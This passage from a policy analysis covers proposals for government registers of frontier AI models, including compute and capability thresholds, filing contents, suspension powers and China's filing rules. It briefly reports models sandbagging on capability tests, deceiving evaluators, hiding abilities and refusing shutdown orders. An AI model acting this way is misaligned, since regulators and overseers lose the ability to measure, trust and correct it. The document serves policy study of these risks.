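In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were probably above 10²⁶. Only nine of the 33 had what Epoch AI calls a high-precision estimate, and eight had no figure because their developers had published too little. Another 22 models were probably below 10²⁵, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it inferred training compute from test scores.

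The mid-2025 count is now well out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ at the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning made a separate forecast for the end of 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

| Date | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Basis |
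|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | Count by Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) | Projection by Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Forecast by Kumar and Manning |
| 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) | Projection by Epoch AI |

Even the highest of these numbers is small for a government register, but the choice of threshold would have affected countries very differently. Four of the 33 models came from Chinese developers, and none of the four was above 10²⁶, so a Chinese register with the higher threshold would have had no known entries in mid-2025. With the lower threshold, it would have included Zhipu's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus and ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Staff from both companies signed the Beijing statement, and Zhipu had released GLM-4 two months before its chief executive signed.

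A government could keep the number of models registered each year steady by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of that run. According to a 2026 summary by Epoch AI, the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of that would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hypothetical large model would then be exempt, though it would be no safer than before. Officials would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

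### Copies and modified versions

These counts treat a model and its variants as one. Epoch AI does not list the modified versions of Llama 3.1-405B separately, and it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together. The Oxford signatories' clause is broader and also covers "open-source copies and derivatives".

The number of entries in the register depends heavily on how the requirement is read. Suppose 10,000 organisations download an open-weight model above the threshold, and 500 publish a modified version. If the original and its modified versions share one entry, the register gains one. If each published version needs its own, it gains 501. If everyone who uses a copy has to register, as the words "sale or use" suggest, it gains 10,001.

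The signatories did not say who should register a modified model. The original developer often does not know who changed its model or how. A platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can see uploads and download counts, but not what happens to a copy afterwards. The person who made the changes knows most about them, and the most natural reading of the clause gives that person the duty, since it covers the "creation" of models, including derivatives. But they may be anonymous or live abroad, which would make a national register hard to enforce against them.

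With a compute threshold, the government would also have to decide whether a modified model's total includes the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the original compute counts, a student who fine-tunes Llama 3.1-405B for an afternoon has made a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. If only the added compute counts, almost no modified model will reach the threshold.

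The Oxford signatories avoided this problem by choosing a capability threshold, but that requires someone to test the modified versions. Heim and Koessler thought that repeating measurements and tests for every fine-tuned version would be extremely burdensome. They suggested retesting modified models periodically, and whenever the changes amount to a new model family. Epoch AI describes early discussions of the EU's rules in which fine-tuned versions would need separate treatment only if they significantly changed the level of risk.

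A register could use the same test of changed risk. This would keep out thousands of trivial entries, such as a model adjusted to write in a company's house style, while covering a version whose maker had removed the safety training. Measuring the added compute would not distinguish these two cases, because both changes need little compute. But the test relies on the person who made the changes to judge the risk honestly, and somebody who has deliberately removed safeguards is unlikely to report it.

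It is also unclear whether a distilled model is a derivative, since its developer may have had only text generated by the original model, not a copy of the model itself. If "derivatives" includes such models, the Oxford clause could cover many small models from developers who have never used an open-weight model. Otherwise, a distilled model would need to be registered only if it passed the capability threshold itself.

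### Combining compute and capability

The Beijing wording, "compute or capability", would help with these gaps only if passing either threshold were enough. The developers of the large and very large invented models would then register before training because of their planned compute. The developer of the distilled model would register once tests showed that the model passed the capability threshold. This is broader than Heim and Koessler's proposal, which uses compute to decide which models to test and so would not require anyone to test the distilled model.

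Under the Beijing wording, somebody would still have to test whether models below the compute line had passed a capability threshold. A developer might not know that its model had passed one, and might prefer not to find out. Developers can choose easy tests, and a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". Results also depend on how much computation the testers allow for each task. A model that fails with the usual amount might pass with a hundred times as much, so the rules would have to specify an amount.

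The EU's AI Act combines the two. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for a high-risk model, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model shouldn't be classed as high-risk. The Commission can also designate a model as high-risk on its own initiative. Fenwick points out that the law lets officials use benchmarks as well as compute, so a distilled model below the compute threshold is not necessarily exempt. But officials would first have to notice the model, and by then its training would be over.

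So the capability threshold covers some models that the compute threshold misses, but too late to give the early notice that a register of training runs could provide. As a partial remedy, Ord suggests two compute thresholds, one at 10²⁶ FLOP for every model and a lower one, at perhaps 10²⁴, for models with further training that lets them benefit from a lot of computation when they are used. A developer knows in advance whether it plans such training, so it could register the run beforehand. The hypothetical distilled model would be covered if its developer trained it this way. Ord concedes that a two-part rule is more complicated and has a less clear boundary.

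A government could also set a low compute threshold for everyone. By Epoch AI's count, at least 324 models were above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, so even that threshold would have produced only a few hundred entries worldwide, excluding modified versions. But a training run of that size cost only about $70,000 at 2024 prices, and chips have become cheaper to use since. University groups and small companies would have to register, which is reasonable if registration means a short form but not if it also requires expensive tests. Most of the models would also be far behind the frontier, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted governments to see "the most advanced AI in their borders".

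## What a register would let a government see and do

IDAIS's Beijing statement doesn't list what developers should report or explain how governments would get their "levers" against dangerous models. The most detailed proposals on both points come from a small group of authors around the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who signed all three statements that mention registration.

### What developers would file

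In 2023 officials knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and each company could only guess what its rivals were building. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a compulsory register to remedy this. The developer of any model slightly beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government. The company would keep the model itself and the data files. A secure office, perhaps in the US Department of Commerce, would keep the descriptions confidential. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might let the office start work before Congress passed a new one. Hadfield was advising OpenAI on policy at the time, and Tim O'Reilly heads a technology publishing company.

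*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea almost into a registration form. Hadfield wrote it with three co-authors, in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, so it extends the 2023 proposal rather than giving it independent support.

| Subject | What the developer would file | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address, emergency contact | – |
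| Size | Total parameters, and how many are active in use | – |
| Compute | Operations used in training and fine-tuning, to within 10 per cent | – |
| Data | Number of tokens, to within 5 per cent, and types such as text or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Design | General architecture, number and types of layers | Details that would let others copy the model |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, name of any cloud provider | Location of data centres |
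| Openness | Whether the public can get the weights, code or training data | – |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | – |
| Tests | Methods and results of tests the developer has run | Any test it has not run |
| Use | Main purposes, and how the company watches for problems after release | What the monitoring has found |

Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Versions of a model could share one entry, but a new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the best existing one by about 20 per cent in size, compute, data or tested dangerous abilities. Only approved officials could read the filings, and anyone else could check only whether a particular model had an entry.

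McKernon and colleagues considered asking for registration during development but decided against it for the time being, because early figures would be less reliable and developers would have to file paperwork on many experiments they never release. They accepted that a model can do harm before release, for example if somebody steals it or its developers lose control of it during testing, and they wanted governments to gain a view of development eventually. Under their proposal, a model would enter the register months later than under the Beijing clause, which includes training runs from the start.

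The proposals and the IDAIS statements use similar language. Hadfield and colleagues wrote that government leaders "lack sufficient visibility", and the Oxford signatories later called visibility "currently missing". Hadfield may have brought the idea to the meeting, but others could have reached it separately. The 2023 commentary, unlike the Oxford clause, does not mention open-source copies, and it would register models, not training runs. Cuéllar signed only the Venice statement, which has the vaguest request of the three. The one link on record is that McKernon and colleagues cite the Venice statement where they recommend international talks on aligning registration rules.

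### What would stay out of sight

Even a complete and honest register would contain only what developers know about their own models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that nobody has a science for predicting how such models will behave once millions of people use them. Hadfield would therefore set the threshold at the point where governments no longer understand the models, without waiting for proof of when models become dangerous. Officials could also compare filings from different developers, which no single company can do. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its competitors had never tested for, officials could ask the competitors about it.

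The largest gap concerns what companies do with models they have not released. Under the 2024 design, a developer could use a new model internally for months without filing anything with the government. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says there is already evidence that models can reach dangerous capability thresholds in internal use before the public gets access. ARI is most concerned about AI systems that do AI research, since they could speed up progress in every other risky field while people check less and less of the work. The companies hold the evidence on how far this has gone, and they have reasons to keep it private.

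A register that followed the Beijing clause would show that a large training run had taken place, but not that the resulting model now wrote most of its developer's research code. ARI proposes that companies file a confidential report every quarter, stating what share of their computing goes to autonomous research and what share of the results a person examines. They would also report any major change within four business days. These facts are about a company's work, so they fit badly into a form about one model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues more generally that rules should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. A government could combine the two approaches by using its register of models to find out which companies must file reports.

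The gap in information about ordinary use is smaller but still matters. Under the 2024 design, officials would learn that a company watches for misuse and what would make it respond, but not how much misuse it had found.

### How a record becomes a power

Hadfield and colleagues would enforce registration by making it illegal for developers to deploy an unregistered model and for customers to use its services. Many countries similarly penalise employers who hire people without checking their right to work. A bank that wanted to buy access to a large model would first look up the model's entry in the register. McKernon and colleagues suggest giving each model a unique identifier and a digital certificate, like those web browsers use to verify websites. They also propose fining large organisations that break the rule a share of their annual turnover.

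This arrangement saves the government much of the enforcement work, because customers do the checking and developers who don't register lose sales. Foreign developers would also have to register if they wanted business customers in the country. A cloud company that runs a model for others would presumably fall under the ban too, though neither proposal deals with hosting separately. The method works less well on private individuals. McKernon and colleagues doubted that prosecuting everyone who used an unregistered chatbot would be a good use of public money.

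Once customers have to check that a model is registered, the government can stop most legal use of it by suspending its entry. The 2023 commentary mentions de-registration only as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive filings. By 2026 Hadfield had extended the idea to dangerous models and called it an "off-switch". If officials discovered a serious enough risk, they would suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Software might check the entry every time somebody sent the model a request. This later version is closer to the Beijing request, in which the controls are meant for dangerous models rather than faulty filings.

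Governments can also act without a register. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, as RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports. The department was worried about the models' hacking abilities and had lifted the controls by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). Officials had little need for a register to find the best-known models of a leading company. A register would help more with a model they had not heard of, or with one that many firms had built into their products. Export controls also do not restrict domestic customers, whereas suspending a model's registration would affect them first.

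### One model, from plan to suspension

Suppose a country registers training runs, as the Beijing signatories asked. A company there plans to train the very large hypothetical model from the threshold examples, which would take 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Month | What happens | Is a duty to register enough? |
|---|---|---|
| January | The company files its plan, with the expected compute and the name of its cloud provider | Yes |
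| March | Officials ask the cloud provider whether the compute figure is right | No, they need a power to demand records from other firms |
| July | Training ends, and the company's engineers start using the model | No, officials find out only if the law requires reports on internal use |
| August | The company's tests show that the model can break into some hospital networks, and it files the result | Yes, but ordering a test that the company had not run would take a separate power |
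| September | The company releases the model, and business customers check its entry before they buy | No, the law must forbid them to use unregistered models |
| November | A rival reports a technique that makes such models far better at these attacks, and officials suspend the entry | No, they need a power to suspend on grounds of danger |
| November | Cloud hosts and customers shut off access | No, the law must treat a suspended model as an unregistered one |
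| December | The company's own engineers are still using the model | No, stopping them takes an order that covers internal use |

The duty to register produces only the filings in January and August, and everything else depends on additional law. Only the January filing gives officials time before the release. McKernon and colleagues set no waiting period in the 2024 design, so the company could file and release the model on the same day, and officials would read about the hospital networks when customers already had access. The Beijing version would have given officials eight months to hire experts and ask questions, although they would still need a further power to delay the release.

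The suspension in November is the hardest decision, since officials would have to judge how much danger justifies it, and other hospitals may by then depend on the model to sort their patients' records. Under the procedure ARI sets out for such a case, named senior officials could order a company to halt development or internal use of a model, or to recall one already on the market. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI would write this power into law separately from any filing duty. Such an order would also stop the engineers in December, whom a suspended registration might not affect.

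### Objections and replies

Some opponents fear that a register would lead to licensing, and its supporters only partly deny this. Hadfield and colleagues called registration a "foundational step" towards licensing wherever lawmakers decide they need it. McKernon and colleagues say they don't intend registration as a first step towards excessive regulation, but they list licences, audits and compulsory off-switches among the things it would make possible. They reply that lawmakers would have to adopt each of these separately, with better evidence than they have now.

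But the off-switch already makes registration much like licensing. If no business may use a model without a valid entry, and officials can suspend the entry, then the entry works as a permit. The remaining difference is the burden of proof, since a registered developer may sell its model until the government shows that it is dangerous. This difference holds only if officials must accept every complete filing, so a registration law would have to require that explicitly. Even a written assurance may not prevent licensing in practice, though. President Trump's order of June 2026 on voluntary model sharing expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, according to a Hoover Institution paper. Two months later, ARI wrote that his administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. A government that wants to control releases may do so with or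 without a register, but a register with published rules would at least make its reasons easier to challenge.

The objection about cost comes partly from Cuéllar, who supports registration. He co-wrote *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article on whether governments could carry out the main proposals for regulating AI. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing could burden those with few resources most, hinder useful safety research and leave the market to a handful of rich companies. Many of the same concerns apply to registration.

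A high threshold would exempt smaller developers, and those above it would mostly report things they already know. ARI would apply its own rules only to companies that have begun a training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have also spent $100 million on training in the past year. A university that fine-tuned a large open-weight model would then be exempt, even if the law counted the compute used to train the original model. The duty to check entries, however, falls on every business that uses a large model, including a start-up with two employees. Looking up an identifier takes a minute, but the start-up must also know whether the model is large enough to need one. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give their big clients a guarantee on this point, and a law could require them to give small clients the same guarantee.

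A register would also gather many companies' secrets in one place. McKernon and colleagues recall the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which exposed 22.1 million records. They would protect the register mainly by leaving out model weights, data centre locations and any design detailed enough to copy. This should make it less useful to a thief who wants to build a rival model. It gives less protection against one who wants to misuse an existing model, because the form asks for successful attempts to get round each model's safeguards, and McKernon and colleagues class test results as hazardous information. Officials could read the most sensitive results at the developer's offices and record only that they had done so, but this would slow comparisons between companies.

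Dishonest filing is a more serious problem. Customers can check that an entry exists, but not whether it is true. Hadfield and colleagues conceded that most of those who complied would mean no harm, but saw a benefit in this because a company that didn't register would attract police attention. A company that registered but left something out would not attract that attention. McKernon and colleagues want compute figures to come within 10 per cent of an independent assessment. Someone would have to make that assessment, but they leave audits for later. ARI proposes sending government examiners into the companies, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, and protecting employees who report violations.

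Recent experience in Europe suggests that unclear duties may cause as much trouble as lies. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software library, to the EU's AI Office. Nor has OpenAI said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. A register should have less of this problem, because a number of operations is easier to define than a serious incident. But its section on tests would have the same problem, particularly if an honest answer could lead to suspension. Companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if they expected to lose their entry for reporting them. ARI promises that no developer would be penalized for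 a truthful disclosure alone, but a company may see the suspension of its main product as a penalty.

A register would give a government the least power over open-weight models. McKernon and colleagues admit that once the weights are public, there is no single point at which anyone could deny access. Suspending a model's registration would still lead law-abiding companies to stop using it, and cloud services and download sites in the country would probably have to remove it. But people who had already copied it to their own machines could keep running it, and those who wanted it for an attack would have no reason to consult the register. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs a downloaded model only for its own purposes should have to check the model's entry.

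The Beijing wording partly allows for this, since the signatories asked only for levers to "stem" distribution and operation. The Oxford signatories had wanted every copy shut down, which no register could achieve once the weights were on thousands of private computers. For these models, a register is useful almost entirely before release. Officials could learn from a filing at the start of training that a company planned to publish the weights, while they still had months to test the model or seek an order against its publication.

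## How the Chinese government responded

According to IDAIS, senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the Beijing statement to them in March 2024. The organisers have an interest in reporting a warm reception, and they do not name or quote any official. Besides registration, the statement contained five red lines, a spending target and a proposal for international audits, so an official could have liked it without having a view on registration.

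IDAIS reports that after the Shanghai dialogue in the summer of 2025, the scientists again presented their statement to senior officials and company executives, but this time it does not describe the reaction. Concordia AI, drawing on official readouts, describes two meetings that Geoffrey Hinton also had with officials around the World AI Conference. Before the conference, Hinton and Andrew Yao met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 top party officials who make up the Politburo. Chen said that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety" and spoke of building a global governance framework. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, who said that China attached great importance to both development and safety.

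The readouts do not reveal which risks they discussed. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the loss of human control over AI, the main subject of his public speeches that week. No official mentions registration in any of these accounts. The officials in Shanghai had little reason to, since the summaries of the Shanghai statement contain no request for a register. Officials had more reason to in March 2024, but the only evidence of what they thought then is the organisers' remark about enthusiasm.

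### What companies already have to file

China had a compulsory filing procedure before the first dialogue took place. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, cover AI that produces text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category broad enough to include nearly any public chatbot.

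1. The provider assesses its own service. Under a standard of February 2024, it puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. It also checks a sample of the training data for forbidden content.
2. The provider sends the results, with a description of the model, its data and its safeguards, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.
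3. Officials in the province examine the papers, and may test the model themselves, before they pass the case to the CAC's national office.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the name of the service and a filing number, which the provider has to display.
5. A company that builds a product on somebody else's filed model has a lighter duty. It registers (登记) the product with the local CAC office and displays the name and number of the model it uses.

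The 备案 procedure works much like licensing, although the word suggests that a company merely puts facts on record. In practice, providers wait for the number before they launch, and officials can send an application back. Companies take the risk of noncompliance seriously. Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement, warned investors that regulators might not always find it in compliance and that this could have "significant legal, financial and operational consequences", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026).

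By January 2026 companies in Beijing had filed more than 200 large models, 30 per cent of the national total, and registered 147 products, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). It puts the city's share of filings and registrations together at 35 per cent. These shares imply about 700 filed models and a little over 300 registered products nationwide. Epoch AI knew of only four Chinese models above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, so the filing system is far larger than a register of frontier models would be, and nearly all of its entries are models that the Beijing signatories were not worried about.

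The city's English announcement and many translations call the filing of models "registration". A reader who sees only the English could conclude that China adopted the scientists' proposal, or even that it did so before they made it. The table compares the two existing duties with the Beijing clause.

| | Filing (备案) | Product registration (登记) | Beijing clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Offering the public a product built on a filed model | Passing a compute or capability threshold |
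| What goes on record | The service and the model behind it | The product and the filed model it uses | Models and training runs |
| Main concern | Forbidden content in answers and training data | The same, with most checks done when the model was filed | Visibility into the most advanced AI, and levers against dangerous models |
| Models for internal use | Exempt | Exempt | Included |
| Power to stop a launch | Yes, in practice | Yes, in practice | Needs a further law |

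The purpose of the filing system explains most of the differences. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the security evaluations as focused mainly on preventing politically sensitive content, and traces this concern through earlier Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A small company that offers the public a chatbot for writing poems has to file, because the chatbot might write a poem with prohibited content. A developer that trained the hypothetical very large model and used it only for its own research would not have to file, since the Interim Measures apply only to AI offered to the public.

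The Chinese government thus has much of the control the Beijing signatories wanted, because it has strong power over what companies may offer to the Chinese public. But it has little of the information they wanted, because the filing rules don't require developers to report training runs or test for the abilities behind the red lines, such as self-replication. Officials may learn about large runs in other ways. China has few frontier developers, and in July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce was able to call in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss their most advanced models. The government may therefore see less need for a formal register, though informal meetings only work if officials already know whom to invite.

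The Beijing Algorithm Registration Center opened on 24 July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement, and companies such as Baichuan and iFlytek soon registered algorithms there. Its name is misleading, because the centre deals mainly with property, as the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation* (2024) shows. It records intellectual property rights in algorithms, helps companies trade data and sells access to computing power from a centre that Huawei co-founded. It also advises companies on preparing their CAC filings, but it has no threshold for dangerous or especially capable models.

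### A proposed threshold in September 2024

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and colleagues call this the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then, but note that the decision did not specify the risks. The decision listed the goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a Western reader can easily mistake a concern about hacking or social stability for one about runaway AI. A senior official from Jiangsu province came closer to the scientists' concerns in a People's Daily article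 on the goal, which called for research on the controllability of general-purpose large models.

Two months later, a Chinese standards body made a proposal much closer to the Beijing clause. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which works under the CAC's guidance, issued the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The framework proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, along with systems used in particular industries. Reasoning capacity is a capability, so TC260 used both measures that the Beijing signatories had named six months before, compute and capability. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, published the English text as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

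TC260's proposal still falls short of the one in the Dialogues' statements. It would register systems rather than training runs, so the authorities might not learn of a model until it was finished. It set no figure for either threshold. It wanted registered systems to have safety protections from design through to maintenance, but it did not propose a power to withdraw dangerous ones. Most importantly, the framework is guidance from a standards committee, so companies are not legally required to follow it. The Chinese term for the registration, 登记备案, combines the names of the two existing procedures, whereas the Chinese versions of the Oxford and Venice statements use 注册, so TC260 may have been thinking of extending the filing system rather than creating a separate register.

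TC260 has revised the framework every September since. The second edition, in 2025, refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The level of intelligence is a kind of capability threshold that a regulator could use to decide who must register. Training compute is not one of the three criteria.

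The 2026 framework covers risks close to the main ones in the scientists' Beijing and Shanghai statements. TC260 warns that AI is showing signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that its development might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. It cites industry reports of models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse orders to shut down. It also notes that developers can't repair every copy of an open-source model after release. Official accounts of the remedies focus more on testing than on registration. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft the framework, told CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, from a CAC technical centre, saw gaps in the regular testing of safeguards and in checks for contaminated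 training data. Spot checks require regulators to know which models exist, but neither official mentioned a register of the most capable ones.

Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides. Five more had joined by July 2025. The signatories promised to test their models and be open about them. Concordia AI found the resulting disclosures fairly generic, with little detail about what any single company did. A government could not use these disclosures in place of a register, because each signatory decides what to disclose.

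### Open-weight models and the promised law

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and in the summer of 2026 officials and scholars discussed restricting this. On 7 July Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for frontier models, possibly including open-weight ones. According to RANE, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 was by then almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. FDD interprets the talks as a sign that Beijing's wish to spread Chinese models abroad was starting to conflict with its worries about their hacking abilities.

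*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes the most detailed scheme, which would divide open-source AI into three tiers. Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, presented the scheme in May 2026 at a round table convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court.

| Technology | Treatment under Chen's proposal |
|---|---|
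| Basic and general-purpose | Filing with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Security assessment and export controls |
| Core technology that bears on national security | No open release in principle, or only a limited one under strict control |

Filing here applies to the least worrying technology, whereas the IDAIS signatories wanted registration for models above a threshold. A frontier developer would have to undergo an assessment it could fail, which is a stricter requirement than registration. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that could help somebody make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. This capability threshold matches two of the Beijing red lines, but crossing it would lead to a ban on publishing the weights instead of an entry in a register.

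Both schemes were still proposals when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. A commentary account run by the state broadcaster had begun explaining the reasoning behind tiers to the public, which suggests some official sympathy. In practice, the government was more permissive. On 27 July the start-up Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3, which had just beaten every rival on a leaderboard for web programming. Cheung and Wang argue that China tolerates such releases because open models partly make up for the country's shortage of computing power, help domestic chipmakers tune their products and let Chinese ministries and banks run AI without depending on a foreign supplier. The government would have to weigh any duty that slowed releases, including demanding registration, against these benefits.

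The government has also promised a general AI law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation and create safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin's report on the briefing, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), notes that the country still had no national law devoted to AI. Wang did not mention registration in the remarks Caixin reports.

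Standards for the whole life cycle could cover training, which the filing rules leave out. Wang also spoke of laws on data, computing power and algorithms, but described them as shared resources that legislation should secure. This makes compute something the state wants companies to have more of, rather than a way to decide which companies to watch. Lawmakers could still write TC260's 2024 threshold into the new law, using that official Chinese body's text as a starting point.

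### Evidence of influence

Several Chinese signatories were well placed to bring the IDAIS proposals to the government. Fu Ying spent her career in the foreign ministry, and Singer and colleagues describe Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. President Xi Jinping has sent Yao a public letter of praise. According to the same study, academics are among the main channels for policy ideas in China, and Tsinghua University, where all three work, is the most prominent source of advice on AI. Their access makes influence plausible, but officials ignore most of the ideas that people with such access bring them.

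The best documented link is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the three helped to build. This network of existing institutions presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. At its launch in Paris in February 2025, the organisers shared a document calling for the international community to know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This resembles the scientists' earlier request in Beijing for visibility into the most advanced AI and for "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version of the Paris document is even closer, as it refers to means (手段) to curb the "distribution and operation" (分发和运营) of such models.

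The two passages are so similar that they are unlikely to have been written independently. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch, and both men had signed the Beijing statement. They or their staff presumably reused its wording. The Paris document keeps the purpose of the Beijing clause but drops registration, the means of achieving it. It also assigns the task to the international community, whereas the Beijing statement assigned it to each government domestically. The organisers may have thought that a domestic duty on Chinese companies was too contentious for a body that needed official approval, or that it did not belong in a text on international cooperation.

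In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the NDRC, said publicly that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI notes that no official had confirmed this before. The NDRC also announced the coming AI law, so the signatories have a connection to one of the bodies involved. But Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own and did not test models or regulate anyone. They think the government supported it largely to gain a place in international discussions. Their employer, Carnegie, is connected to the dialogues through its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed the Venice statement. That might incline them to see influence, which gives their doubts about CnAISDA's power at home more weight. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging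 AI Risks* adds that CnAISDA may also lose its international role to a newer, China-led world AI organisation.

TC260's proposed threshold is the strongest candidate for IDAIS influence on registration itself. Its timing and its pairing of compute with capability are consistent with that influence. However, no known drafter's account or citation in the framework connects it to IDAIS. TC260 could have taken the idea of a compute threshold from President Biden's order or the EU's AI Act, both already in force, and China already had a filing requirement. The dialogues may have made the idea more respectable in Beijing, but the same framework could quite possibly have appeared without them.

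Timing alone is poor evidence that the dialogues influenced Chinese policy, because so many bodies were writing about AI in this period. The framework came out one day after the Venice meeting ended, too soon to have been drafted in response. The Third Plenum took place four months after the Beijing statement, but its short reference to AI could as easily reflect the international summit at Bletchley Park, which China had attended, or the party's older interest in controlling information.

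Some of the relevant ideas were also circulating in China before the first dialogue. In 2019 Fu led work on a set of AI principles that included safety and controllability. In 2021 an advisory body under Xue called for keeping AI under human control in ethical norms it published for the science ministry. By September 2023 a group of scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had published a model AI law that proposed permits for AI on a "negative list" of risky uses and filing for the rest. So even where the signatories did persuade officials, they may have done so through their work in China, and the dialogues may have recorded views they already held.

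The Chinese leadership's list of AI safety measures has been fairly stable and does not include registration. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated the list in July 2026, adding laws and regulations, in a speech that MIRI quotes, and TC260 copied the longer version into its framework two months later. The Venice statement also discusses emergency response and early warning, which gives some support to the case that the dialogues influenced the leadership. But Zheng Nanning, the expert known to have briefed the Politburo in April 2025, is not listed as a signatory of any of the first four IDAIS statements. Three months after the briefing, Zheng, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned at the Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training could exceed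 "the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

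## How American and European governments responded

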